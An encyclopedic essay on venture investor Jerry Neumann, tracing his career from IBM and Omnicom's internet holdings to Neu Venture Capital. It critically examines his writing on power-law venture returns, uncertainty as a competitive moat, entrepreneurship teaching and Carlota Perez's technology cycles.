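# Jerry Neumann: venture investor, teacher and writer on technology cycles and AI

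## From mainframe engineer to venture investor and teacher

Jerry Neumann is a retired New York venture investor who founded Neu Venture Capital, taught entrepreneurship at Columbia University and writes the blog Reaction Wheel. He had invested in new technology for nearly three decades when the business magazine Colossus published his essay "AI Will Not Make You Rich" in 2025, during an investment boom. The essay argues that customers will gain most from artificial intelligence, while its builders and investors will gain little. Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast devoted an episode to it, *Jerry Neumann on the Problem With Investing in AI Right Now*.

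### How venture investing works

Venture capital is money invested in young, risky companies in exchange for shares, in the hope that a few become very valuable. A new software company can seldom borrow, because it has no profits to pay interest with and little that a bank could seize, so it sells shares instead. The seed round, usually the first sale to outside investors, pays for a small team and an early product. If customers like the product, the company sells more shares in later rounds (Series A, Series B and so on), normally for more money and at a higher price per share. Early investors can rarely sell before an exit, when a larger company buys the startup or the startup lists its shares on a stock exchange.

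In an interview that Columbia posted as *Dave Lerner Interviews Neu Venture Capital founder Jerry Neumann*, Neumann said that writing the check is easy: "The hard part is getting a bigger check back at the end." An investor who puts $100,000 into a seed round that values the company at $5 million gets a 2 percent stake. If three later rounds each sell a fifth of the company to new investors, that stake shrinks to 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 1 percent. If the company then lists at a value of $1 billion, the stake is worth about $10 million, a hundred times the original investment. If the company closes, as many startups do, the stake is worth nothing. A sale at a low price can also leave the seed investor with almost nothing, because later investors often hold preferred shares, which entitle them to take their money out first.

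### IBM, Prodigy and the first internet boom

Neumann worked in hardware before becoming a venture investor. After earning bachelor's and master's degrees in electrical engineering at Columbia, with the classes of 1988 and 1990 according to Columbia University's *Reaction Wheel*, Neumann joined IBM and worked on the S/390 series of mainframes. According to Reaction Wheel's *About*, the job was to design a very small part of the microcode execution engine. Microcode is the layer inside a processor that breaks each program instruction into the elementary steps the circuits can perform.

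Neumann earned an MBA from New York University in 1993, then took a consulting job at Deloitte & Touche, where he ended up in the restructuring group. *Mr Jerry Neumann*, an entry in KANDO's investor database, gives the fullest chronology of these years and dates his move to the online service Prodigy to 1995. Prodigy had been a walled garden, where subscribers dialed in and saw what the company chose to put there. As director of finance, Neumann was part of the management team that turned it into an ordinary internet provider and portal.

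Omnicom, one of the largest advertising groups in the world, hired Neumann from Prodigy to run Communicade, its subsidiary for buying stakes in internet companies. Communicade was an early investor in agencies that built websites and online advertising, including Razorfish, Agency.com and Organic. The timing was very good, and in interview remarks collected by the blog The Waiter's Pad (2019), Neumann admits to starting in 1997 and making a great deal of money "even though I didn't know what I was doing."

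Omnicom's *Annual Report on Form 10-K for the Year Ended December 31, 2001* (2002) shows the scale of the luck. Razorfish listed in April 1999, and Omnicom owned 32.4 percent of it immediately afterward. Agency.com, in which Omnicom held 36 percent, listed that December at $26 a share. In 2000 Omnicom sold some of its Razorfish shares for a pre-tax gain of $110 million. But *Agency.com Finalizes Seneca Buyout* (Joyce, 2001) reported that by October 2001 Agency.com's shareholders were accepting $3.35 a share, 87 percent below the listing price, and Razorfish was trading at around 20 cents.

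By then the holdings had left Omnicom. Judge Ralph Winter described the deal in a federal appeals court opinion, Winter (2010), *In re Omnicom Group*. In the first quarter of 2001, Omnicom and a private equity firm, Pegasus Partners, agreed to create a company called Seneca Investments. Omnicom contributed $47.5 million in cash and Communicade, whose internet holdings it valued at $277.5 million. In return it took $325 million of non-voting preferred stock. Pegasus promised $25 million and received all the common stock. Omnicom received the preferred stock in May 2001, according to its annual report, which describes the same structure.

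KANDO says Neumann "formed" Seneca and acquired the portfolio from Omnicom. He cannot have bought it personally, because Pegasus held all the common shares and Omnicom the preferred, so "formed" can mean at most that he helped set up or run the company. Seneca took Agency.com private and bid 33 cents a share for the rest of Organic. Internet News' *Omnicom Likely to Absorb Agency.com, Organic* (2002) reported that Omnicom confirmed in June 2002 that it meant to take both agencies back. WARC, a marketing publisher, later reported the repurchase of Agency.com. Among Seneca's other companies, Taleo went public and WebMD bought eMedicine.

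Omnicom's shareholders sued over the transfer in June 2002, alleging that the company had used Seneca to keep internet losses off its books. The appeals court ruled for Omnicom in 2010. It assumed for the sake of argument that the accounting was fraudulent, but held that the shareholders had not shown that the alleged fraud caused the fall in Omnicom's share price. The defendants were Omnicom and four individuals, not including Neumann.

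### Root Markets

In 2005 Neumann went from investing to co-founding a startup, Root Markets, which tried to trade marketing leads on something like a financial exchange. A lead is the contact information of a consumer who has asked about a product, say by filling in a web form for a mortgage quote. Lenders pay for it because the person is already shopping. Brokers sold leads over the phone, and nobody could be sure of the going price. Inman's *ROOT Exchange lets mortgage brokers shop sales leads* (2006) described how buyers on the company's exchange posted bids, sellers posted asking prices, and everyone saw the same figures. Seth Goldstein, the chief executive, hoped this would stop fifty brokers from calling Wells Fargo, each pretending to have better leads than the others.

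Root also had a product for consumers. ClickZ's *Following the Lead to a More Transparent Future* described the Root Vault, a store for personal data that began with a browser add-on recording which pages a person visited. Users would decide who saw their data and get something in return. For instance, they could share a credit report to get a lower interest rate on a loan.

The Chicago Board of Trade (CBOT) invested in the company, and its chief executive, Bernard Dan, joined the company's board and spoke of trading futures in internet leads. CBOT's announcement named Goldstein and Lewis Ranieri, a pioneer of mortgage-backed bonds, as the founders, but Columbia and Neumann's biography list Neumann as a co-founder.

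Root, an exchange for mortgage leads, did not survive the collapse of the mortgage market. A lender that has stopped lending has no use for leads at any price, however transparent. That seems enough to explain the failure, although KANDO's biography calls the company "way ahead of its time".

### Neu Venture Capital

Neumann went back to investing and started Neu Venture Capital, a one-person firm, in 2008. In *Neu VC*, a blog post announcing the firm's website, Neumann (2011) explained that the site used a company name and the plural because people expect an entity to last longer than an individual, but conceded, "We is just me". According to the same post, Neumann expected to add more value as an investor than by founding another startup, and planned to go on investing for fifty years.

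Neumann wrote small checks. NFX's *Investing Profile*, an undated entry in an investor directory, gives a range of $50,000 to $200,000 and a preferred size of $100,000. Such sums matter to a company only at the very beginning, and Neumann tried to be the first investor and to stay closely involved for the first couple of years, which included helping to raise the next round. That help mattered because a seed-stage company that cannot raise a second round usually runs out of money before anyone learns whether the idea was good.

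One person can only do this for a few companies at a time, so most of the work was turning companies down. In interviews between 2014 and 2017, Neumann described receiving ten pitches a day, rejecting 80 percent immediately and 80 percent of the rest after reading the slides, which left about one in 25. Neumann then slept on the decision, explaining that a snap judgment would always be yes. Neu made five or six new investments a year in the mid-2010s. If ten pitches arrived every working day, it funded roughly one in 450.

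A list from about 2015, which Columbia reproduced from the blog, has 28 current holdings and seven companies already sold, including the online bank Simple, which went to BBVA, and the mobile analytics firm Flurry, which went to Yahoo. Many of the companies are in advertising technology and data analysis, fields that Neumann knew from Omnicom and Root. Most are obscure today, except for Datadog and The Trade Desk, the two that HarperCollins Leadership's *Jerry Neumann Books & Biography* singles out. Datadog, which went public in 2019, sells software that companies use to monitor their servers and applications. The Trade Desk, which went public in 2016, runs a system through which advertisers bid automatically for space on websites, apps and television. Columbia University's *Jerry Neumann*, from its industrial engineering department, credits Neumann with seed investments in two of the 30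 largest software companies, presumably these two.

Two other sources give larger totals. According to Columbia University's engineering school profile, *Jerry Neumann*, he has invested in more than 70 startups, which together created more than $100 billion in market value. In Reaction Wheel's *Reactions to “We Have Learned Nothing”* (2026), Neumann wrote of thirty years of experience with "more than a hundred companies". The two figures do not conflict, because an investor with board seats, advisory posts and a past in consulting comes to know many companies without owning a stake in them.

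The $100 billion is the total value of the companies, not Neumann's profit, and nearly all of it belongs to founders, employees and other shareholders. Someone who owned a tenth of a percent of the total would hold $100 million. Columbia does not give Neumann's share, and small seed stakes shrink with every later funding round, as in the example above. His profit also depends on when he sold and how much he put into companies that failed. The figure does support the claim that Neumann found at least a few very small companies that became very large.

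### Teaching, writing and retirement

While investing, Neumann taught Managing Technological Innovation as an adjunct professor in the department of industrial engineering and operations research at Columbia's engineering school. In *Managing Technological Innovation, Spring 2019 Syllabus*, Neumann (2019) promised to cover both theories of innovation and the practical methods of small, fast-growing companies. The course was required for undergraduates majoring in engineering management systems. By his count, Neumann taught it for 15 years to more than 1,000 students.

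Neumann appears to have stopped teaching at Columbia in 2025. Columbia University's *Managing Tech Innovation* (2025) lists Gerard A. Neumann, his formal name, as the instructor that spring. Columbia University's *Spring 2026 Industrial Engineering and Operations Research E4998 section 001* (2026) lists Brandon Procak as the instructor a year later. Neumann's own May 2026 post refers to his Columbia years in the past tense, although the biography on his blog still uses the present tense.

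When Neumann taught, he found that he didn't fully understand some ideas that had seemed clear when he read about them. Much of his blog, Reaction Wheel, reads like the result of having to explain ideas to other people. By May 2011 it was running on Google's Blogspot service and dealt largely with advertising and media. It later moved to its own address, where the posts grew into long essays on venture returns, competition and uncertainty. A 2015 post set out the economist Carlota Perez's theory of technological revolutions.

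Neumann wrote *Founder vs Investor* (HarperCollins, 2023) with Elizabeth Zalman, a co-founder of StrongDM, a company in his portfolio that controls access to firms' databases. Zalman gives the founder's view and Neumann the investor's. They argue that founders and investors need each other but want different things, and manage better once each knows how the other thinks. For example, a founder whose entire wealth is in one startup may want to accept a $50 million offer for it, while an investor with thirty startups, most of them failing, may prefer to hold out for a billion to cover the losses on the others.

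Neumann ended up investing for fewer than twenty years, not fifty. The business publication Commoncog introduced Neumann as a retired venture capitalist in *Jerry Neumann Q&A on AI Will Not Make You Rich* (2025), its November invitation to members to discuss the AI essay, and Neumann talked about the reasons for leaving on the Odd Lots podcast. Writing has taken up some of the time that investing used to. Colossus' *About Us* lists Neumann as a contributing editor of the magazine, whose founder, Patrick O'Shaughnessy, had interviewed Neumann on a podcast in 2017. Neumann's second essay for Colossus, "We Have Learned Nothing", which was announced in Reaction Wheel's *The Monoculture of Startups Methods* (2026), appeared in March 2026. It questions whether the startup methods Neumann had taught at Columbia work.

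## Startup returns, protection from competition and the teaching of founders

Most companies in a venture portfolio return little or nothing, while one or two may return a hundred times the money invested. On Reaction Wheel, Neumann tried to work out how uneven these returns are and how the rare successful company keeps its profits once competitors notice them. In 2026 he asked whether the methods universities teach founders make them more likely to succeed.

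### Power laws in venture returns

Human heights cluster around an average. American men average about 5 feet 10 inches, and perhaps one in a billion is taller than 7 feet 4. Venture returns look more like a power law, a distribution in which a few outcomes are so large that they make up much of the total. If X is the multiple of the original investment that a company returns, the chance of beating some multiple x is

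P(X > x) = (m/x)^a, for x ≥ m.

Here m is the smallest return the formula covers, and a, the tail exponent, determines how quickly large returns become rare. If a is 1, one company in ten returns more than 10 times m and one in a hundred returns more than 100 times m. Huge returns are more common when a is smaller.

The formula also gives the likely return on the best investment in a portfolio. Among n investments, the expected number that return more than x is n(m/x)^a. Setting that number to 1 and solving for x gives m·n^(1/a), which is roughly what the best of the n returns. With a = 1.25, the best of 10 investments returns about 6m and the best of 100 about 40m. By contrast, the tallest of 100 men is typically only three inches taller than the tallest of 10.

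Neumann (2015), in *Power Laws in Venture*, put the exponent for venture capital close to 2. This is the exponent α of the density p(x) = Cx^(−α), the curve whose area gives probabilities, and it is one larger than the tail exponent a. Neumann's α of 1.96 therefore means a = 0.96, so the best of 100 investments returns about 120m. Mistaking 1.96 for the tail exponent would give only about 10m.

The figure of 1.96 comes from a simple model of growth. A company's value grows at a steady rate g until its exit. The time to exit is random and averages i years, and a company that has not yet exited has the same chance of exiting in any month. It returns more than x times the investment only if it grows for more than ln(x)/g years. The probability of this is e^(−ln(x)/(gi)), which equals x^(−1/(gi)), a power law with a = 1/(gi). By Neumann's rules of thumb, investors hold a company for four years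 on average and expect growth of 30 percent a year, or 26 percent with continuous compounding. So a = 1/(0.26 × 4) = 0.96.

Neumann acknowledged that growth slows as companies get larger, so he compared the model with 16 estimates of the exponent α for venture funds, angel investors and young companies. They range from 1.68 to 2.27, and all but two are below 2. Neumann saw a cluster around 1.96, although the middle of the list is closer to 1.85. He calculated many of the figures from summary charts, with a margin of error of 0.1 to 0.2, so the true value could lie on either side of 2. Returns may not follow a power law at all. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the returns follow a bell curve, can look much the same in a limited sample.

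The average of a power law is infinite if its density exponent is 2 or less. Above 2, the average is am/(a − 1), where a is the density exponent minus 1 and m is the smallest possible value. No company can be worth an infinite amount, so real returns must have an upper limit. But with an exponent of 2 or less, past results are a poor guide to the average because they may not include the rarest successes. In *Power Laws in Venture Portfolio Construction*, Neumann (2017) took 1,137 angel investments that had returned an average of 2.43 times the money invested. Adding rough estimates for seed investments in Google, Uber and WhatsApp, of 10,000, 5,000 and 3,000 times the money, raised the average to more than 18 times. Neumann admitted to cherry-picking the three companies, but the example shows how much a few missing successes can change the average.

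For the same post he simulated thousands of portfolios. A third of the companies returned nothing, a third returned exactly the money invested, and the rest followed a power law with a density exponent of 1.98. The assumption that two thirds make no profit seems reasonable. According to Fortune (2017), the investment firm Cambridge Associates tracked 27,259 venture investments made between 1990 and 2010 and found that the share making no profit peaked at 79 percent in the dot-com bust and had not risen above 60 percent since 2001. The simulated portfolios had these chances of reaching each return:

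| Companies in portfolio | Money back or better | Double or better | Triple or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 29% | 17% |
| 40 | 92% | 44% | 24% |
| 100 | 99% | 57% | 30% |
| 900 | over 99% | 94% | 50% |

Neumann concluded that an investor needs to back 34 companies for a 90 percent chance of getting the money back. He wrote that an even chance of doubling it requires 85, though his full table shows even odds at about 70. He advised making the portfolio "as large as you can make it", provided that the extra companies are good enough to keep the density exponent below 2.

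Investors disagree about whether they can meet that condition. Dave McClure, who founded the seed investor 500 Startups, recommended at least 50 to 100 companies. Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, thought that anyone with 100 was probably being sloppy, because so few businesses deserve conviction. The simulation can't settle this, because it draws the hundredth company from the same distribution as the first. Some evidence favors McClure. Cantos' *What AngelList Data Says About Power Law Returns In Venture Capital*, a set of notes on a study by the investment platform AngelList, puts the return on the whole early-stage market at about the 75th percentile of managers, so an investor who bought a little of everything would have beaten most of those who tried to choose. Neumann was in between. He suggested making 30 investments in *Non-Unicorn Investing*, an episode of the podcast The Full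 Ratchet, and his list of investments from about 2015 had 35, including the companies already sold.

In 2026 Neumann used the power law to explain why the biggest startups are bigger than they used to be. More founders start companies, he wrote on Reaction Wheel, so the largest outcome "and even the average outcome" will be bigger. He is right about the largest outcome, whatever the exponent. But if the exponent a is greater than 1, the expected average is am/(a − 1), where m is the minimum outcome, for both 10 companies and 10,000. The median average across many portfolios rises as the number of companies in each grows, because a small portfolio usually misses the rare huge success. With a = 1.25 and m = 1, it climbs from 1.7 for a single company toward the expected average of 5.

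If a is 1 or less, the expected average is infinite even for one company, and the typical average rises without limit as the portfolio grows, though slowly when a is just below 1. In Neumann's simulation, the typical portfolio doubles its money with about 70 companies but needs about 900 to triple it. So the remark is true of typical averages but not, in general, of expected ones.

### Uncertainty as a moat

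A company whose value grows 30 percent a year takes more than seventeen years to become a hundred times as valuable, and competitors have all that time to copy it. It therefore needs a moat, which is anything that keeps competitors from taking away a company's profits. In *A Taxonomy of Moats*, Neumann (2019) traced moats to four sources, which are the state, special know-how, scale and what he called system rigidity, the difficulty of changing one part of a complicated system. For example, an office that has trained its staff on one program and connected it to five others may not switch to a better one.

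A new company cannot have most of these moats. It has no scale, its staff have not worked together long enough to develop skills that outsiders can't copy, and no customer has built a routine around its product. It may own a patent, but if everyone knew what the patent was worth, the owner could sell it to an established company for that amount, and founding a startup would add nothing.

Neumann argued that founding a startup is worthwhile because nobody knows what the patent or the idea is worth. This is Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which the odds themselves are unknown, unlike in roulette. The search companies that Larry Page and Sergey Brin approached in the 1990s could not calculate what Google's technology would earn, and none offered anything close to its eventual value. Large companies dislike putting money into something they can't forecast, so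 they wait, which gives the startup time to build a moat against competitors. When the startup's success removes the uncertainty, rivals with more money arrive. If it has not built a moat by then, they will copy the product and compete away its profits.

Neumann (2020) explained in *Productive Uncertainty* that the delay is longer for some kinds of uncertainty than for others. The main doubt about a new technology is usually whether it will work, which Neumann called novelty uncertainty. Launching a working product settles that doubt for everyone, including competitors. The doubt about a new market is how customers, suppliers and governments will react to one another. Neumann called this complexity uncertainty, and it can last for years after the launch.

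When Amazon began, for example, nobody knew whether people would buy books without leafing through them or asking a bookseller's advice. Its early sales showed that some people would, but not how large the market would become. Barnes & Noble therefore did not commit fully to selling online, and Amazon used the time to build its brand. By the time the market was clearly large, a newcomer had to win customers from a store they already knew.

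Solyndra had no such grace period because it sold a new kind of solar panel in an existing market, where buyers could compare it with other panels from the first day. Neumann blamed the same mistake for losses in clean technology, where investors put in $25 billion between 2006 and 2011 and got back half.

Clayton Christensen, the Harvard professor who wrote *The Innovator's Dilemma*, had found a similar pattern among makers of disk drives: startups that entered new markets were far more likely to succeed than startups that offered only new technology. He argued that established companies listen to their existing customers, who don't ask for products meant for other people. Neumann thought this incomplete. Amazon was already an established company when it became a leader in cloud computing, which its shoppers had not asked for. Genentech, by contrast, succeeded by using a new technology,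 genetic engineering, to enter the existing market for insulin. In Neumann's view, large drug companies hesitated because they doubted that the process would work at scale, which gave Genentech time to develop expertise they couldn't easily copy.

Genentech also shows how flexible the theory is, because whenever a startup with a new technology succeeds, one can say that the uncertainty lasted long enough. Neumann chose examples whose outcomes he knew, and uncertainty kept rivals away from plenty of startups that never found customers. Barnes & Noble's caution fits Christensen's explanation as well as Neumann's. A better test would be to rate how uncertain a group of new markets looked before anyone knew the winners, then check whether large companies entered the more uncertain ones later. Until someone does this, the theory is most useful as a prompt for investors to ask what will keep competitors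 out while a startup builds a moat, as Neumann later did about AI.

### "We Have Learned Nothing"

If nobody can calculate a startup's odds, a standard recipe for success seems unlikely. In *Embracing Uncertainty in Entrepreneurship Pedagogy*, Neumann (2021) wrote that uncertainty is what makes running a startup different from running any other company. Yet he reviewed fifty years of entrepreneurship textbooks and found that from the 2000s they had moved from small-business management toward a few step-by-step methods.

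The best known of these methods is Lean Startup, which Eric Ries popularized. Founders quickly build a rough version of the product, measure how customers respond, and improve it or "pivot" to a different plan. In Steve Blank's customer development, founders interview potential customers to test their assumptions before spending much on the product. Effectuation is Saras Sarasvathy's account of how experienced entrepreneurs work. They start with the skills, money and contacts they have, risk only what they can afford to lose, and let their goals emerge along the way.

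Neumann collected 116 course syllabi, nearly all from American universities. Lean Startup appeared in 73 percent of them, customer development in 63 percent, design thinking in 35 percent and effectuation in 9 percent. Design thinking, also popular in the 2000s, has founders observe users and try out prototypes. At least one of the four methods appeared in 97 percent of the syllabi, and Neumann's own Columbia course taught three.

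"We Have Learned Nothing", his March 2026 essay for Colossus, uses survival figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics to test whether this teaching works. The figures give the share of companies founded in a given year that are still operating one year later, two years later and so on. If the methods worked, companies founded after they spread should last longer, but Neumann found no improvement over about thirty years. He had taught more than 1,000 students, and wrote that if the methods didn't help them, "I had wasted their time and my own."

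One of his explanations is that business is a Red Queen's race, in which everyone improves and nobody gains on the others. A restaurant that interviews its diners and improves its menu takes business from the restaurants nearby. If they all do it, people eat better, but just as many restaurants may close. A founder who follows the same method as everyone else therefore gains no advantage, however good the method. Neumann advised founders to look for a strategy that others aren't using.

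### Replies to the critics

On Reaction Wheel in May 2026, Neumann answered his critics and marked each objection as valid or not. Some had objected that the Bureau's figures cover all new companies, so restaurants and plumbers far outnumber technology startups. Neumann agreed that better data would help, but he rejected the objection because he thought useful methods should still have some visible effect on the figures.

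The arithmetic supports the critics. If 2 percent of new companies use a method that raises their five-year survival from 50 to 60 percent, survival among all new companies rises by 0.2 percentage points, too little to notice on a chart. Neumann had a better answer in figures from Norway. Morten Ansteensen, who had invited him to speak at the university NTNU, plotted the curves for all Norwegian startups and for technology startups alone, and both were flat.

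Other critics said founders were applying the methods incorrectly. Neumann dismissed this as an excuse that could protect any method from any evidence. Others suggested that many new founders had lowered the average quality and hidden the benefit. He replied that the curve had stayed flat while the number of founders rose and fell, and that nobody knows how to rank founders by aptitude. He also rejected the idea that success means failing faster, arguing that founders who discover an idea is bad usually pivot instead of closing, so a method that exposed bad ideas would still raise the survival rate.

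But he accepted several objections. The curve is suspiciously flat, because very little else in the economy stays that stable for thirty years. Some unknown mechanism may be holding the failure rate steady and hiding the effect of the methods. Experienced founders seem to do better than first-timers, so they must be learning something. Good founders may always have talked to customers and tested products, even before these habits had names. He also accepted that under the Red Queen explanation founders still need the methods, because anyone without them would fall behind. He became less critical of effectuation, which might help founders find different strategies instead of leading them all to the same one.

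### Randomized trials of founder training

Neumann also granted that, with so many confounding factors, he "wouldn't know where to begin" with a randomized trial to settle the question. But random assignment is the standard way to deal with such factors. If researchers choose at random which founders get the training, a recession or a difference in talent should affect both groups about equally.

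Arnaldo Camuffo of Bocconi University and colleagues had already run such trials. They began with 116 Italian startups in Milan in 2016 and published the results in 2020 as *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*. They split the startups into two groups and gave both ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market and judging whether an idea was feasible. They also taught one group to form a theory of why the business should succeed, derive predictions from it and test them rigorously, as scientists do. They collected data from the founders 16 times over about a year. The founders with the scientific training were more likely to abandon their idea or make a radical pivot, and they earned more revenue.

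Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, pooled that trial with three more, in Milan in 2017, Turin in 2018 and London in 2019, for a total of 759 companies. The training again made founders more likely to drop their idea. It also made them more likely to pivot radically once or twice, rather than never or more often. Performance improved too, and the estimated effects were similar across the four trials. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that the training makes founders more doubtful of their own ideas and more efficient at finding better ones.

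These results weaken Neumann's answer about failing faster. If good training leads more founders to give up on bad ideas, it could leave the survival rate flat, or even lower it, while saving founders years of wasted work. The results give less support to the methods in the syllabi, because the control group was also learning to get feedback from the market. The trials therefore compare a stricter approach with something close to ordinary startup training, rather than with no training.

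The evidence also comes from a single research program. FORRT's *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists only one replication of the 2020 trial, the 2024 study by the same lead author. If returns follow a power law, a sample of a few hundred companies is too small to show whether training produces more of the rare, very large successes that account for most of the value.

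The trials also don't contradict the Red Queen argument. Trained founders may do better partly by taking customers from untrained founders, and that advantage would disappear if everyone had the training. Researchers could test this by training most of the founders in some cities and only a few in others, then comparing survival and total sales across the cities.

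## Technology cycles and the forecast of 2015

In October 2015 Neumann was recommending Lean Startup and customer development, methods he would question a decade later. He argued that they suit a period when technology changes slowly and predictably, and that such a period was beginning. He based this on Carlota Perez's theory of technological revolutions, which he had presented at a conference held by the software company Percolate. He published an expanded version of the talk on Reaction Wheel as *The Deployment Age*.

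### How a technological revolution unfolds

Perez set out the theory in her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. She counts five revolutions since the eighteenth century. Each begins with a "big bang", an innovation that shows how much money a new technology could make, and each runs into a bubble and a recession partway through. Perez (2015), in *From long waves to great surges*, gave these dates:

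| Revolution | Big bang | Boom | Recession after the boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | Arkwright's mill, 1771 | British canals | 1793–97 |
| Steam and railways | The *Rocket* locomotive, 1829 | British railways | 1848–50 |
| Steel and heavy engineering | Carnegie's steel plant, 1875 | London-funded infrastructure abroad | 1890–95 |
| Oil, cars and mass production | Ford's Model T, 1908 | The 1920s in America | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the US |
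| Information and communications technology (ICT) | Intel's microprocessor, 1971 | The internet, then housing and finance | 2000–03, and from 2008 with no end date |

A revolution needs several technologies that improve together and make some important input cheap. In the ICT wave, that input was the microchip. Intel developed its first microprocessor for a calculator, but cheap processors proved useful in almost every industry. Few people saw this during the first phase, irruption, and established companies had invested too much in older ways of working to change quickly.

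A few financiers backed the new companies anyway. Most of these investments failed, but Intel and Apple made so much money that other investors followed. By the late 1990s investors were funding almost anything connected with the internet, and telecom companies were laying far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed. Perez calls this phase frenzy. Irruption and frenzy make up installation, the speculative half of a revolution.

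When the bubble bursts, investors become cautious, and governments gain the support for regulation that they lacked while people were getting rich. Congress passed the Securities Acts after the crash of 1929 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on company accounts, after the dot-com crash. The cables laid during the dot-com boom were still in the ground, and the surviving companies could use them cheaply.

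In the second half, deployment, established companies spread the technology through the rest of the economy. During deployment's first phase, synergy, customers know what they want, and companies compete by making products cheaper and easier to use. Jobs last longer and incomes become more equal. In the last phase, maturity, markets fill up and worthwhile improvements run out, as happened to American manufacturers in the 1970s. Financiers then look for something new to fund, which starts the next revolution.

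Neumann admitted that it took him a while to understand the difference between financial capital and production capital. Financial capital belongs to outside investors, such as venture capitalists, who want a return and do not much care what produces it. For them, he wrote, "nine losing bets and one that pays 12x is a good year". Production capital is money that a company's managers spend on improving what the company makes. These managers plan, and treat a failed investment as bad management.

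Perez (2004), in *Finance and technical change*, made a somewhat different distinction. A manufacturer has to think long term because its equipment, staff and suppliers are tied up in one technology, while a financier can move the money elsewhere. Bryan Cantrill, a co-founder of the computer company Oxide, told Neumann something similar in September 2025 on the company's podcast, Oxide and Friends. Cantrill had worked on a risky new product inside Sun Microsystems, and thought the great advantage of corporate money was patience, because Sun did not need to find a buyer for the project within five or ten years. Neumann replied that companies differ, but that corporations in general had become less willing to take risks since the 1990s.

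Neumann used the 1950s as his example of deployment. The fifty largest American companies were much the same at the end of the decade as at the start. Productivity growth had moved from making trucks to using them, especially through containerization, which began in 1956 and moved freight in standard boxes that pass between ship, train and truck. He also cited the economic historian Alexander Field, who reported one count of basic innovations that fell from 48 in 1935–39 to none in 1955–59. The zero is hard to believe, since engineers built the first integrated circuits in 1958, and may only reflect how long people take to recognize a basic innovation.

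### The forecasts

Neumann wrote that a 2013 paper by Perez placed the ICT wave in its deployment period. From this he drew two main forecasts for the next ten years.

He expected computing to become ubiquitous but invisible. People would call online stores and app-based taxi services simply stores and taxis. Calling a thermostat "Internet-enabled" would sound like calling a vacuum cleaner an electric broom. A company could no longer sell a product on the strength of the technology inside it, so it would have to make the technology easy to use.

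He also expected innovation to spread to every department as modest, planned improvements, and companies would no longer need special teams protected from the usual rules. Neumann thought Lean Startup and customer development suited this kind of innovation but were old practices under new names. IBM had kept staff in its customers' offices in the 1950s, and RAND Corporation researchers had urged the Air Force to develop aircraft in short steps, learning from each. He argued that such methods improve a known product, but that Steve Jobs could not have come up with the Apple computer by interviewing customers.

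Neumann argued that corporate venture funds would lose their purpose too. In his view, large companies buy stakes in startups mainly to learn what changes are coming, which they don't need to do when change is predictable. They would instead buy companies outright or do the research themselves.

The theory was also awkward for Neumann, who was still a venture capitalist. If deployment had begun, "financial capital's job is done." Operating companies would take over funding computing, and founders working on the next revolution would find it almost impossible to raise money. Neumann was puzzled that prominent venture capitalists such as Fred Wilson and Marc Andreessen championed a theory that made them irrelevant.

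Founders in the 1950s could find it very hard to raise money on good terms. The Eckert-Mauchly Computer Corporation, a pioneer of commercial computing, sold itself to Remington Rand in 1950 because it could not raise the money to stay independent. In 1957 Ken Olsen, the founder of the computer maker DEC, gave up 70 percent of the company for $70,000. DEC was worth $400 million by 1972, and Olsen's share was probably worth less than a tenth of that. Neumann thought Olsen accepted the deal because he had no alternative. When a reader took the talk for advocacy, Neumann answered, "I hope to God that Perez is wrong".

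### Venture capital in the 1980s

The amount of venture investment in 2015 was hard to explain if speculative money was retreating. Neumann raised this problem himself in reply to a reader who thought the theory's timing was off. He pointed to his January 2015 essay, "Heat Death: Venture Capital in the 1980s", in which he asked whether venture capitalists were still speculating (Reaction Wheel, 2015).

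In 1978 regulators allowed pension funds to treat venture capital as a prudent investment, and annual commitments to venture funds rose from $218 million that year to $3.6 billion in 1983. In 1983, 173 technology companies went public, a number not reached again for twelve years. But the median fund's annual return fell from about 30 percent in 1982 and 1983 to about 8 percent in 1988, and experienced investors did as badly as newcomers.

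Investors crowded into whatever had just worked. Venture capitalists funded 53 new disk drive companies between 1981 and 1983. By 1983 more than 70 were competing, and prices and profit margins fell sharply. Investors then turned to safer businesses. The share of venture money going to new and very young companies fell from 25 percent in 1980 to 12.5 percent in 1988, while the share going to buyouts of established companies rose from zero to about a fifth. Some funds backed retailers, and they herded there too. After Staples did well, investors put nearly $200 million into at least 16 office-supply chains.

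Neumann concluded that "the fatal flaw of the '80s was fear". He argued that venture capitalists had always avoided unproven technology, but had made their best investments by betting on unproven markets, as Apple's early backers did. This argument anticipated his later distinction between new technologies and new markets. In 2015 he saw investors again demanding proof of a market before investing.

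Jack Tankersley, who entered the business in 1978 and co-founded Centennial Funds, disagreed and blamed the stock market (Tankersley 2015). In 1983 investment banks could take almost any company public, so almost any fund looked brilliant. After that the market for new shares was mostly closed, and funds that had paid high prices expecting a quick sale were stuck. His own firm had made excellent returns in the late 1970s on unadventurous businesses, including a jeweler and a yogurt maker.

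Neumann's figures fit this account at least as well as his own. Returns fell after the stock market closed to new companies, and much of the retreat from young companies came later still, so poor returns may have caused the fear. It is also difficult to use the 1980s to support "The Deployment Age", because Perez's dates place them in the installation period, before the greatest frenzy of the ICT wave. Timid investors in 2015 could therefore just as well have been a sign of another boom.

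### Ten years later

Neumann wrote that if the theory predicted the next ten years correctly, it would have "in good part proved its power". The theory's boldest forecast, about venture investment, did badly. US venture investment was roughly $80 billion in 2015 and more than $300 billion in 2021. It then fell by about half in two years, but stayed well above the 2015 level and rose again as investors put money into AI companies.

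On Oxide and Friends, Neumann argued that much of this money was venture capital in name only. Investors might, for example, build a self-driving car company to sell to a manufacturer that needed one. He called this "front running production capital" and admitted he had done something similar. He once backed a startup because he thought he could sell it to Microsoft if it failed, which is what happened.

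Neumann had already asked in 2015 whether venture capital was still speculative, so the defense that cautious venture investing counts as production capital was not an afterthought. But he had also told a reader that the two periods differ in who invests, not in how much they invest. By that standard the forecast failed, because venture funds are outside financiers even when they invest cautiously. If their cautious investing does count as production capital, it is hard to see what amount of it could prove the forecast wrong.

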